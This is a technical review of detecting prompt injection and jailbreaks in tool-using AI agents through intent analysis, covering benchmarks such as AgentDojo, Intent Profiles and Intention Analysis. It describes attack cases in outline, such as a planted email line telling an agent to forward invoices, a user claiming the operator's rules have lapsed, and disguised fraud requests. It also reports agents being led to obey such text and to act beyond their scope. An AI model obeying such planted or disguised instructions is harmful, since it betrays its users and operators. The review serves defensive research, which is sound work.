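# Detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks in deployed agents by analyzing intent in stages

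## What the detector has to catch, and what "intent" means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as email, web search or a payment system. The company that runs the agent, called the operator, gives it standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before anything the user writes. The agent also reads tool output, such as the body of an email, a calendar entry or the text of a web page. Some people use user messages or tool output to try to make the agent break its rules or drop its task. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get forbidden help, and a prompt injection is an attempt to slip new instructions to the agent.

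A detector is any component that marks an input or an action as an attack or as harmless. Many detectors judge the wording of a text. Intent analysis means identifying the request in a text, or the action the agent is about to take because of it, and judging that instead.

### One email agent, three attacks

*Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026) describes an agent that sorts a company's email. It labels messages as urgent, informational or needing follow-up, and it must not send replies or delete anything without explicit authorization, even when a user asks. Suppose the agent has tools for sending and deleting anyway, for when someone does authorize their use.

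Suppose a user asks this agent to write a convincing fake bank notice as part of an invented story. This is a jailbreak in which the user is the attacker and the people harmed are the strangers who will receive the notice. A detector can screen the user's message before it reaches the agent, or screen the agent's reply. It needs very little information about email sorting, because the rule against helping with fraud applies to every agent built on the same model.

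Another user tells the agent that the operator's instructions have lapsed and that it should now empty a shared mailbox. This is direct prompt injection, which is user input written to override the operator's instructions. The attacker is again the user, but the attack harms the operator and colleagues who needed the mail. Deleting email is an ordinary task for software, so a detector that screens the user's message can catch this attack only by comparing the message with what the operator has allowed. A detector can also run just before the delete command does.

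In the last case, an outsider sends the company an email containing a line that tells the agent to forward the month's invoices to an outside address. The user has only asked the agent to sort the morning's mail. This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker never interacts with the agent directly, and the victim is the user, who may never see the line. Screening the user's message won't catch the attack, since that message is harmless. The detector has to screen the tool output before it reaches the agent, or check the forwarding command against the user's request before the command runs.

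Writers do not always distinguish jailbreaks from direct injections. Google's security team, in an April 2026 post about injections on the public web, treats jailbreaking as a kind of direct injection, and a single message can be both. The distinction is still useful when building a detector, because each type of attack has to be checked against something different. A jailbreak breaks the model developer's rules, a direct injection breaks the operator's rules, and an indirect injection hijacks the user's task.

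### Why position and wording do not settle it

Conventional software can keep commands and data in separate places, but a language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the tool output as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), told a conference that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries inside that sequence (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Chat software puts markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and training gives the model only a tendency to favor text after one marker over text after another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) concludes that an agent cannot tell instructions from data "by position alone", so a line in an email can redirect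 it as readily as a line from the user.

Even perfect knowledge of position would not be enough, because people ask agents to act on what they read. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, includes one in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored as a file, so the payee and the amount have to come from that file. In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) raise the harder case of an email full of to-do items that the user wants done. They argue that the only secure way to support this is for the user to label the email as trusted.

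Wording is the other obvious clue. A keyword list flags text containing a known phrase, typically some version of an order to disregard earlier instructions. An attacker can evade the list by rewording the order or scattering it across the text so that no single passage matches. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) calls such defenses reactive because each new phrasing gets through until someone adds it to the list.

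Keyword lists also flag harmless text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections across 1.2 billion web addresses and in two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 31,206 matches. A partly manual review confirmed 15,387 of them, just under half. The false matches included tutorials, documentation, source code and news articles, in which people were writing about injection without attempting it. Google's team had the same problem and had to check its phrase matches with a language model and then with human reviewers.

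A classifier, a small trained model that gives a text a score for being an attack, can catch phrasings that no list contains, but what it catches still depends heavily on its training data. Liu ran fifteen released detectors on several benchmarks. One of them, PIGuard, had 1,116 full inputs from the BIPIA benchmark in its training data. It caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's, each time with the threshold set so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts. Another comparison by Liu suggests that unfamiliar wording does not explain this gap. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of 62 attack sentences from another collection, as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside an agent's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones from its training data and 55.8% of the new ones. So a classifier can miss an attack whose exact words it was trained on when they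 appear in a form of input it was not trained on.

The web scan by Khodayari and colleagues also indicates roughly how common planted instructions are. In the web crawl alone, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. The largest group told automated readers to produce garbage, thousands more tried to stop AI companies from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and only 13 across all sources tried to extract secrets. In tests on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The injection counts are a minimum because a phrase search cannot find reworded attacks. They also cover only public pages, not inboxes, where an attacker can pick the victim. Google's team found that its count of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the attacks remained crude.

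Practitioners worry about prompt injection more than these numbers would suggest. They ranked it first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because companies work hard to hold attacks off. That may well be right, but it is hard to check because the public record looks the same whether an attack was blocked or never attempted.

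### Four things called intent

Two papers reach seemingly opposite conclusions about intent, and both are right because they use the word to mean different things. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injections on the web vary more in intent than in form. Wang and colleagues build their detector on the observation that the form varies endlessly while the intent stays the same.

Khodayari and colleagues use "intent" to mean the sender's aim, such as promoting a product, keeping a scraper away or exposing a bot. No detector can observe a person's aim. A detector can at best infer it from the words, and a student, a hired tester and a thief may all type the same words.

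Wang and colleagues use "intent" to mean the task that a text asks for. They treat every injection as an attempt to add an unauthorized task to the model's work, whatever its phrasing or the sender's goal. A detector can identify that task from the text itself, so the task is a more practical target than the sender's goal. But identifying the task does not show whether the agent would have acted on it.

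Kang and colleagues define intent as the instructions that the model is about to follow. Their example is an email full of commands, in which a professor explains how to submit homework. A detector that looks for commands will flag the email, but nothing has gone wrong if the model treats those commands as content to summarize. On this view, an instruction in untrusted text matters only once the model is going to act on it, so an injection that the model ignores has failed.

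The remaining sense is the agent's purpose, what it was deployed to do. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, separate this from the user's intent, treating the purpose as trusted and the user's intent as untrusted. They draw the purpose from company policy and the agent's role and configuration, and condense these into a structured description called an Intent Profile. The purpose and the user's legitimate request together make up the permitted task, the standard for judging everything else.

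An example adapted from Copty and colleagues shows how these can differ. A security analyst receives the email with the line about forwarding invoices, pastes it into an agent whose job is to examine attacks, and asks how this one works. The analyst's aim is innocent. The message asks for an analysis, which is what the agent is for, though a careless reader might also see a request to forward invoices. If the model is about to write the analysis, nothing is wrong, and a keyword list would have raised a false alarm. If the model is about to forward invoices, an attack is succeeding, even though the analyst's aim, the text and the agent's purpose have not changed.

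Now suppose the analyst pastes the same message into a travel-planning agent by mistake. The aim is still innocent and the task is still an analysis, but the task is outside this agent's purpose. The right response is probably a polite refusal with no security alert. Copty and colleagues call such requests "out-of-scope". They distinguish them from "abusive" requests, in which someone deliberately repurposes an agent without trying to compromise it, and from "malicious" requests, which have an explicit attack objective. Comparing a request with the agent's purpose is enough to separate out-of-scope requests from benign ones. Separating out-of-scope requests from abusive ones requires guessing the sender's aim, so mistakes are more likely there.

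Checking an action against the agent's purpose can also miss attacks. If the company allows its email agent to forward invoices, a planted order to forward them may fit that purpose even though the user never asked for it. This is a good reason to build a detector in stages that draw on more than one of these senses of intent.

### Detection, training and restriction

A detector screens what passes between the model and the rest of the system without changing either, which is why Liu calls detectors the easiest defense to adopt. Developers can instead train the model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. They can also restrict the system around the model, by keeping untrusted text away from the component that plans actions or by withholding the tools an attacker would need.

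Restriction gives the firmest guarantees. If the email agent has no tool for sending mail, the order to forward invoices fails even if it fools the model. But then the agent can't forward anything for its user either. Kang and colleagues add that restrictions do little against attacks that leave the agent's sequence of actions unchanged, such as a phishing link in an email summary. A planted line that gets a scam labeled "urgent" would be similar, since labeling is the email agent's job. Fogel also described attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. Kang and colleagues object to training because it is costly and its effect on the model is hard to interpret.

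According to Coker, OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and limiting what the model is permitted to do and what its outputs can reach. A detector then has the narrower job of reducing how often attacks get as far as those limits.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the email agent has ten messages to summarize, each a separate task for the user. Six are harmless and four carry planted instructions. Without a detector, the agent would obey two of the four planted instructions and so leave those two summaries unwritten. The operator adds a detector that withholds every message it flags. It flags one harmless message and three of the four attacks, and the attack it misses is one of the two the agent would obey.

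| Measure | Definition | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless inputs that the detector flags | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR) | Share of attacks that the detector flags | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | Share of attacks that the detector misses | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted | 1 of 4 (25%) |
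| Utility | Share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes | 5 of 10 (50%) |

The detector has halved the attack success rate, from two in four to one in four, but has also cut utility from eight tasks in ten to five. One of the three lost summaries is the false alarm. The other two come from messages whose planted instructions the agent would have ignored anyway, so losing them did not improve security. Deleting only the planted lines from the three attacks would bring utility back to eight in ten. Kang and colleagues' system has a similar mode, which masks the suspicious passage and runs the model again.

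The false-negative rate and the attack success rate are equal here only by coincidence. If the detector had instead missed an attack that the agent ignores, the false-negative rate would still be 25%, but the attack success rate would be zero. This difference matters when comparing intent-based detectors with others, because a detector like the one by Kang and colleagues is supposed to not flag an instruction that the model ignores, and a plain count of detected attacks would score that as a miss.

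Detectors can raise false alarms on ordinary tool outputs. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to update a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returns a short confirmation that the password has changed. Liu reports that PIGuard gave this confirmation a score of 1.00, so an agent that drops flagged outputs would fail the task even though there was no attack. In real inboxes, far fewer than four in ten messages are attacks, so even a small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms for each real attack.

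### AgentDojo

In separate papers, Copty, Kang, Liu and Wang all tested detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, the team-chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, then paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and banking 16 and 9, which gives 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 attack cases. The attack text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. After each run, fixed checks on the simulated environment determine whether, for example, money moved or an email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model to score the runs because an injection that fooled the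 agent might also fool the scorer.

They report utility both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, a task counts only if the agent completes it without any of the attacker's side effects. In mid-2024 the models they tested solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even with no attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% once a detector was in place. Those figures are too old to describe current models, but researchers have kept using the design. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of task-and-attack combinations at over 900. AgentDojo's supplied attack texts are mostly generic. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any specific attack, and they intended others to add adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response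 to the defense. A low attack success rate on the supplied texts alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that a detector works.

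## Stating what the agent is for

An intent check compares a request or an action with a reference, which is a statement of what the agent should be doing. The reference could be the model developer's general safety policy, the operator's system prompt, the user's current request or a written profile of the agent. The choice matters because the check can't detect violations of rules that the reference leaves out.

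### Four possible references

A general safety policy lists harms that no agent should help with, such as fraud. It needs no setup and would cover the fake bank notice from the earlier example, but it doesn't include any particular company's rules. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service agent not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take a remark as authoritative advice about delays. Talking about the weather is harmless, so only a detector with access to the airline's instruction could flag it. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) adds that many company rules concern procedure, such as verifying a customer's identity before issuing a refund. An agent can break such a rule even when everyone in the conversation is honest.

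The system prompt contains operator rules, and Wang and colleagues take the agent's permitted tasks from it. It is the obvious reference for direct injection, in which the user tries to override those rules. But system prompts tend to be incomplete. Copty and colleagues observe that many describe the agent's job, such as HR assistant or travel planner, without specifying which tools, data or actions are outside it. Other company rules may be in documents the developer never copied into the prompt.

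Putting the limits in the prompt doesn't guarantee the agent will keep to them, either. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 agents whose system prompts listed allowed and forbidden behavior, then asked them factual questions on unrelated subjects. Agents running on the open-weight model Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99.3% of the plain questions, but only 28.7% once another model had rewritten them to look like part of the agent's job. With Llama-3.3 (70B), refusals fell from 69.7% to 4.2%. Newer models may do better, but drops this large are a good reason to check scope separately.

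For indirect injection, where the user is the victim, the user's current request is a better reference. OpenAI's documentation for its *Prompt Injection Detection* check gives the example of an agent that tries to wire money after the user asked about the weather. Meta's *Alignment Check* describes a monitor that also compares actions with the user's stated objective. The request doesn't help when the user is the attacker or is mistaken. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that if a user asks to delete the wrong file, its system has no basis for stopping the deletion. A vague request also produces a loose policy, which might permit harmful actions.

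Sapien, a Google system, is meant for general-purpose assistants. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the only fixed purpose of such an assistant is to do what the user asks, which is too broad to be useful. A fixed rule on sending money would have to either permit it, which allows theft, or forbid it, which blocks legitimate refunds. So Sapien has a language model write a new policy for each request, an approach that *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposed earlier. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to read the transaction history first, and then limit payments to senders and amounts listed there.

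A user's request sometimes lacks the detail needed to tell the intended action from the attacker's. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran Progent, a system that generates rules from each user's request, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 were on two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account, so no rule drawn from the request could separate the right account from the attacker's.

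Yu and colleagues instead compile rules from a written policy document. One rule allows payments only to parties that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. No attack succeeded under the compiled rules, but in one of the two bill tasks the legitimate account number appeared only in the bill, so the rule blocked the real payment too. Without an attack, the agent completed 79.2% of tasks with no defense, 70.8% under the compiled rules and 62.5% under Progent. The difference between the two defenses is not statistically significant with only 16 tasks.

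### The Intent Profile

An agent with a specific job does have a purpose that someone can write down in advance. Copty and colleagues' *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper from November 2026, develops this idea in the most detail. Copty and colleagues build their Intent Profile from three sources that they treat as trusted:

- Organizational intent (O) covers company policy, legal obligations and security rules.
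- Role intent (R) covers the job the agent does in the organization, including when it must hand over to a person.
- Developer intent (D) covers what the builder put into the agent, such as its system prompt, tools and workflows.

When the sources conflict, organizational intent (O) overrides the agent's role (R), which overrides the developer's intent (D), written O ≻ R ≻ D. A lower source can fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it can't permit what a higher one forbids. If a developer gives a travel agent a payment tool but the agent's role rules out payments, the agent isn't allowed to make them. The order leaves out the user's request because that is what the detector has to judge.

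A language model reads the three sources and writes a five-part profile. The sample entries below adapt the travel assistant example from Copty and colleagues' March 2026 blog post, with some details added for illustration.

| Part | What it covers | Entry for a travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission, expected outcomes and success criteria | Help customers plan trips to France |
| Function | Tasks and workflows the agent may perform | Recommend destinations, draft itineraries, give travel tips |
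| Tools | Tools the agent may use, and on what conditions | Search travel information; no bookings, payments or access to customer accounts |
| Data | Permitted sources and limits on sensitive data | Public travel information and the customer's own preferences; treat food preferences and allergies as sensitive |
| Boundary | Prohibited behavior, and when to refuse, redirect or escalate | Help only with travel planning; never reveal internal data or other customers' details; refer multi-country trips to a human agent |

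Copty and colleagues then define what it means for an agent to keep to its profile. A run of the agent consists of a user request followed by a series of observable behaviors, such as answers, tool calls and changes to memory. Let $a_t$ be the behavior at step $t$, $h_t$ the agent's context at that point and $P$ the profile. The function $C(a_t, h_t, P)$ equals 1 if the behavior is consistent with the profile and 0 if it is not. The run shows Intent Preservation if

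$$C(a_t, h_t, P) = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

and Intent Drift if $C(a_t, h_t, P) = 0$ for at least one step. Nobody can compute $C$ perfectly, so a real detector only approximates it.

Under this definition, a bad request leads to drift only if the agent acts on it. For example, a travel agent might read a hotel review containing a planted order to send the customer's allergies to an outside address, but it drifts only if it sends them. The definition is also stricter than a permission check, because an agent that uses an authorized tool for a purpose outside its job has still drifted.

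### Classifying five requests

Detectors often have to decide before the agent has done anything, so Copty and colleagues also sort requests into the classes described earlier, checking in a fixed order. Any explicit attack objective, such as gaining unauthorized access, makes a request Malicious. Of the remaining requests, those consistent with the profile are Benign. The rest are Abusive if the user is deliberately repurposing the agent, and Out-of-Scope if not. Here is how five requests to the travel agent come out:

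| Request | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan four days in Lyon for a vegetarian | Benign | It fits the agent's purpose and function |
| Improve a cover letter for a job application | Out-of-Scope | It isn't travel planning, and nothing suggests deliberate misuse |
| Write the code for a shop's website, with each page presented as a stop on an itinerary | Abusive | The disguise suggests that the user knows the agent isn't for this |
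| List other customers' itineraries, with a false claim to be an administrator | Malicious | The user wants unauthorized access |
| Plan a week in Nice with one lunch in Monaco | Undecided | The profile doesn't define a multi-country trip |

Monaco is a separate country, so on a strict reading the last request is for a multi-country trip, which the agent should refer to a human. But lunch across the border could also reasonably count as a detail of a French holiday. The scheme only labels requests as consistent or inconsistent with the profile, so a detector will pick one reading, possibly a different one each time. In their blog post, Copty and colleagues recommend asking the user for clarification when a request is permitted but unclear. That wouldn't help much here, because the customer's request is clear and the gap is in the profile, which the operator has to fix.

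### Does a profile improve detection?

Copty and colleagues tested the profile on a benchmark of synthetic requests to 35 agents. For each sample, a fixed procedure chose the agent, the action and the correct label before a language model wrote the text. Of 1,000 candidates, 887 passed the automated checks, and a manual review of 100 of those found 98 correctly labeled.

They then had one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, classify the samples with different amounts of background. The input-only version received the user's request, conversation history and tool outputs. The raw-context version also received the company policy, role description and agent configuration. The profile-based version received the Intent Profile in place of those documents. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's samples that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct.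 Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the four classes' F1 scores.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 | Benign | Out-of-Scope | Abusive | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-only | 43% | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% |
| Raw-context | 45% | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% |
| Profile-based | 79% | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% |

The raw documents contained everything that went into the profile, but with them the classifier missed nearly all the out-of-scope requests, usually labeling them benign. Using the profile instead raised macro-F1 by 34 points (95% confidence interval 29.5 to 39.0), as the last two rows show. On the simpler task of separating malicious requests from all others, the classifier reached an F1 of 72% with the profile and 50% with the raw documents, while the trained classifier PIGuard reached 36.8%.

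Such a large gain from reorganizing the same information is somewhat suspicious. MAI-Thinking-1 both wrote the profiles and filtered the benchmark samples for quality. The profiles and the remaining samples may therefore reflect the same assumptions about where an agent's scope ends, which would inflate the gain.

*PolicyGuard* offers a partial cross-check. Kang, Yu and Hwang had a model verify an airline agent's actions against company policy, using either the raw text alone or the text plus a checklist derived from it. They measured the share of 50 tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts. With GPT 5.4, the share was 46% without a verifier, 48% with the raw policy and 58% with the checklist added. The checklist's advantage over the raw policy was also 10 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Kang, Yu and Hwang do not consider the advantage statistically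 established. Structure probably helps, but this is a different measure and the gains are much smaller.

Kang, Yu and Hwang also tried the checklist without the original policy, blocking any action with an unmet item. The verifier then blocked 60% of the actions it checked, up from 44%, and the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks, because the policy text had helped the verifier recognize items that didn't apply. This suggests keeping the source documents available alongside a profile.

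Copty and colleagues next tested whether a profile helps recognize drift after a run has finished. They ran an undefended GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo and obtained 10,536 usable runs, 97 without an attack and 10,439 with one. The attacks succeeded in 2,480 runs, and the monitors, which also used GPT-4o, had to separate these from the others. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen successful attack a higher score than a randomly chosen other run. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Precision is the share of flagged runs that were successful attacks.

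| Monitor | AUROC | Precision at 0.5 threshold | Detection rate at 0.5 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Run and raw configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Run and Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |

AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor, uses the user's request as its reference. The profile-based monitor beat it on AUROC, but AlignmentCheck was much more precise at the fixed threshold. The figures imply that the profile-based monitor raised false alarms on about 9% of the runs without a successful attack, and AlignmentCheck on about 1%. Copty and colleagues reply that the two monitors' scores are not on a common scale, and that their profile-based monitor is particularly strong at low false-positive rates. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms can't also catch more attacks, so at AlignmentCheck's false-alarm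 rate the profile-based monitor could catch at most about 93% of attacks, against AlignmentCheck's 91%.

AgentDojo's own checks supplied the labels, which is an advantage of this test. But the test's profiles also included rules about how far to trust tool outputs and where the values in a tool call may come from, so some of the gain may be due to those rules rather than the statement of purpose. The 97 harmless runs are also too few to estimate false alarms in ordinary use.

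The last experiment used the profile to change what the agent reads. In this method, called input alignment, a model removes or narrows anything in the request, history or tool outputs that conflicts with the profile, or blocks the input altogether. The experiment compared input alignment with DataFilter, which strips out injected instructions using the system prompt as its reference. A simulated agent responded to each method's version of the input, and another model judged the response. A response succeeded if it completely fulfilled a benign request or completely refused any other request.

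| Class of request | No protection | DataFilter | Profile-based alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 97% | 90% | 91% |
| Out-of-Scope | 49% | 67% | 85% |
| Abusive | 85% | 90% | 96% |
| Malicious | 44% | 66% | 66% |
| Average of the four | 69% | 78% | 85% |

The rise from 78% to 85% comes almost entirely from out-of-scope and abusive requests. The profile only matches DataFilter on malicious requests, and it scores six points lower than no protection on benign ones. Rewriting the system prompt to include the profile's limits had a smaller effect, averaging 83% compared with 81% for the best alternative.

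Running costs should be manageable, because a model extracts the profile once per agent and again only when the configuration or policies change. The detector runs on every interaction, but Copty and colleagues expect that a smaller, faster model could handle this narrower job. They haven't measured how much less accurate it would be.

They also did not test adaptive attackers. Their threat model lets the attacker know the agent's general purpose and tools, but they used attacks from existing families and did not revise them to get past a profile. An obvious revision is to present a forbidden request as part of the agent's job, which worked well against the agents that Lei and colleagues built.

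### When the policy is incomplete or contradictory

The company and role policies in the Microsoft benchmark were short synthetic summaries. Real policies are harder to work with. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark based on a real company's retail policies, reports that those policies score 11.89 on a reading difficulty scale, compared with 7.94 to 9.55 for policies in earlier benchmarks.

Even simplified policies have gaps like the one about Monaco. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the airline policy from the benchmark τ²-bench and found 15 points at which a competent agent could justify more than one action. For example, the policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but doesn't address whether a customer may cancel and book a new flight instead. That could count as a forbidden change or as two separate, permitted actions. In two tasks with this gap, the benchmark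 rewards a refusal in one and the change in the other. Agents succeeded on 37% of attempts at tasks affected by such gaps, compared with 51% on the rest.

An order of precedence can't settle the rebooking case, because both readings come from the same document. Cao looked for gaps by checking whether each clause covers the situation at hand, handles edge cases and combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on unstated assumptions. An operator could check a profile the same way before deployment. Tools can also close gaps. Two ambiguities in the benchmark's retail policy didn't affect any results, because the ordering tools rejected the disputed actions.

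Turning a policy into rules can introduce further mistakes. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from the same benchmark's policies. The model turned a clause requiring authentication before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. A stronger model made some of the same kinds of mistake. *PolicyBank* (2026) makes the general point that enforcement systems assume the specification is complete and correct, so they enforce any flaws it contains.

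### Keeping attackers out of the reference

Copty and colleagues assume that the policies, role descriptions and agent configurations are authentic, and that an attacker can't alter them or the extraction process. Everything else depends on this, because a policy under an attacker's control is equivalent to no policy, as Tiffany and colleagues put it. The assumption is reasonable for a policy document on a restricted company server. It is less reasonable for the agent's configuration if outside suppliers wrote some of the tool descriptions it includes. A false permission hidden in one of those descriptions could end up in the profile and affect every user until someone corrected it.

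Microsoft's security guidance *MCP06* recommends keeping system prompts and tool instructions in protected storage and treating everything tools return as untrusted. Sapien separates its inputs similarly. The model that writes its policies starts from only the user's request and the tool documentation, because Tiffany and colleagues do not assume this model could resist an injection. They treat the documentation as accurate.

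Some requests make complete separation impossible. If a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, nobody can write the full policy without reading the list. Sapien leaves the part that depends on the list blank and fills it in once the agent has fetched the list the user named. This avoids giving the agent blanket permission at the start, but anyone who can edit the list can presumably still influence what the policy allows.

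## Recovering the real request from a disguised prompt

A detector must identify the real request before it can compare it with the agent's purpose. Jailbreaks make this hard by disguising a forbidden request with a story, a role for the model to play, or an encoding (the same text rewritten in other symbols). For example, the earlier request for a fake bank notice, without its invented story, is a request to help with fraud. Several methods try to recover the real request from its disguise.

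### Naming the intention before answering

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* that a disguise works because the model attends too much to the story or role and too little to the harmful question inside it. Their method, Intention Analysis, calls the same model twice, first to name the user's intention and then to answer, and needs no extra training. Later researchers have tried to improve on it.

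Let $P_{sys}$ be the system prompt, $P_{usr}$ the user's message and $I_{rec}$ an instruction to analyze it. The symbol $\oplus$ joins two texts. The analysis call is

$$R_{st1} = \text{LLM}(P_{sys},\; I_{rec} \oplus P_{usr}).$$

The instruction $I_{rec}$ tells the model to identify the essential intention behind the message, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality. The model must open with a fixed phrase and must not answer the message yet. For the bank notice, $R_{st1}$ should state that the user wants a fraudulent notice presented as fiction. The answering call then adds a further instruction, $I_{ct}$:

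$$R_{st2} = \text{LLM}(P_{sys},\; I_{rec} \oplus P_{usr},\; R_{st1},\; I_{ct}).$$

Here the model's input is the whole exchange so far, including the original message. $I_{ct}$ is the instruction to answer with the intention in mind while keeping to the model's own security restrictions. The user receives $R_{st2}$, which is either help or a refusal. The method produces no separate verdict for an operator to log, although another component could derive one from $R_{st1}$.

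Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on up to five collections of attacks. Some attacks were disguises that people wrote and shared in online jailbreak communities, and others came from programs that search for effective wording. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 ordinary requests with those of an older model. The table gives results for four of the eight models.

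| Model | Average ASR, no defense | Average ASR, Intention Analysis | AlpacaEval win rate, no defense | AlpacaEval win rate, Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 2.85% | 66.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 13.8% | 0.06% | 78.8% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% | 3.73% | 86.4% | 78.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.96% | 0.16% | 80.3% | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't significantly compromise helpfulness, but Llama3-8B's nine-point drop seems hard to dismiss. Llama3-8B also had little to gain from the method, because a short safety reminder in its system prompt cut attack success to 0.13% without a second call. The same kind of reminder left attack success at 48.0% on Vicuna-7B, which had much weaker safety training.

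The scoring is another reason for caution. For every collection except the community prompts, an attack counted as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The list includes apologies and the single word "illegal", so a response that supplied the fake notice and added that using it is illegal would count as a blocked attack. The method's instructions mention ethics and legality, which could make such words more common and exaggerate the measured benefit. The community prompts are better evidence because GPT-3.5 classified those responses as harmful or not, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. On these prompts, the attack success rate against Vicuna-7B still fell from 48.4% to 3.42%.

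The attacks were also largely fixed in advance. For example, Zhang and colleagues took one string of characters that a program had found by attacking two Vicuna models and reused it against all the other models. The results therefore don't show what happens when an attacker keeps revising a prompt after each refusal.

It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from identifying the request. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every stated intention with a placeholder or random tokens, attack success on the community prompts stayed below 10%, which they attribute to the two-step format of the conversation. A model can also identify a harmful request and then fulfill it. Among models that completed the analysis nearly every time, the share of harmful final responses ranged from 0.3% to 19.3%. The test for completion was lenient, since an analysis counted as successful if it began with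 the required phrase.

### Training the model to recover the request

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, retested Intention Analysis against attackers who revise their prompts. In the PAIR attack, a second language model rewrites the whole prompt after seeing the target's response. PAIR had three rounds of 15 parallel attempts and counted as successful if any attempt worked. Adaptive Attack starts from a handwritten template and searches for an effective ending. For comparison, they included DeepInception, a fixed template that hides the request in a layered story.

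They also proposed a replacement, Intent-FT, which trains the model to work out the intention. Training starts from 100 disguised harmful prompts, each paired with the plain request behind it. Call the disguised prompt $q_a$ and the plain one $q_v$. A teacher model sees both and writes a passage of reasoning, $y_{\rho}$, that leads from $q_a$ to $q_v$. It then writes a safe reply, $y_s$. The model in training sees only the disguised prompt and learns to produce both pieces of text:

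$$q_a \;\longrightarrow\; y_{\rho} \oplus y_s.$$

The plain request serves as an answer key that is never shown to the model. Yeo and colleagues add at least five times as many harmless prompts in the same format, so that the model also states the intention behind ordinary requests. In use, the software ends every prompt with a marker that makes the model state the intention first. The answer follows in the same response, so there is no second call.

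The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each response for harm from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

| Model | Defense | DeepInception | PAIR | Adaptive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 49% | 88% | 90% |
| | Intention Analysis | 0% | 32% | 17% |
| | Intent-FT | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 63% | 99% | 99% |
| | Intention Analysis | 0% | 89% | 92% |
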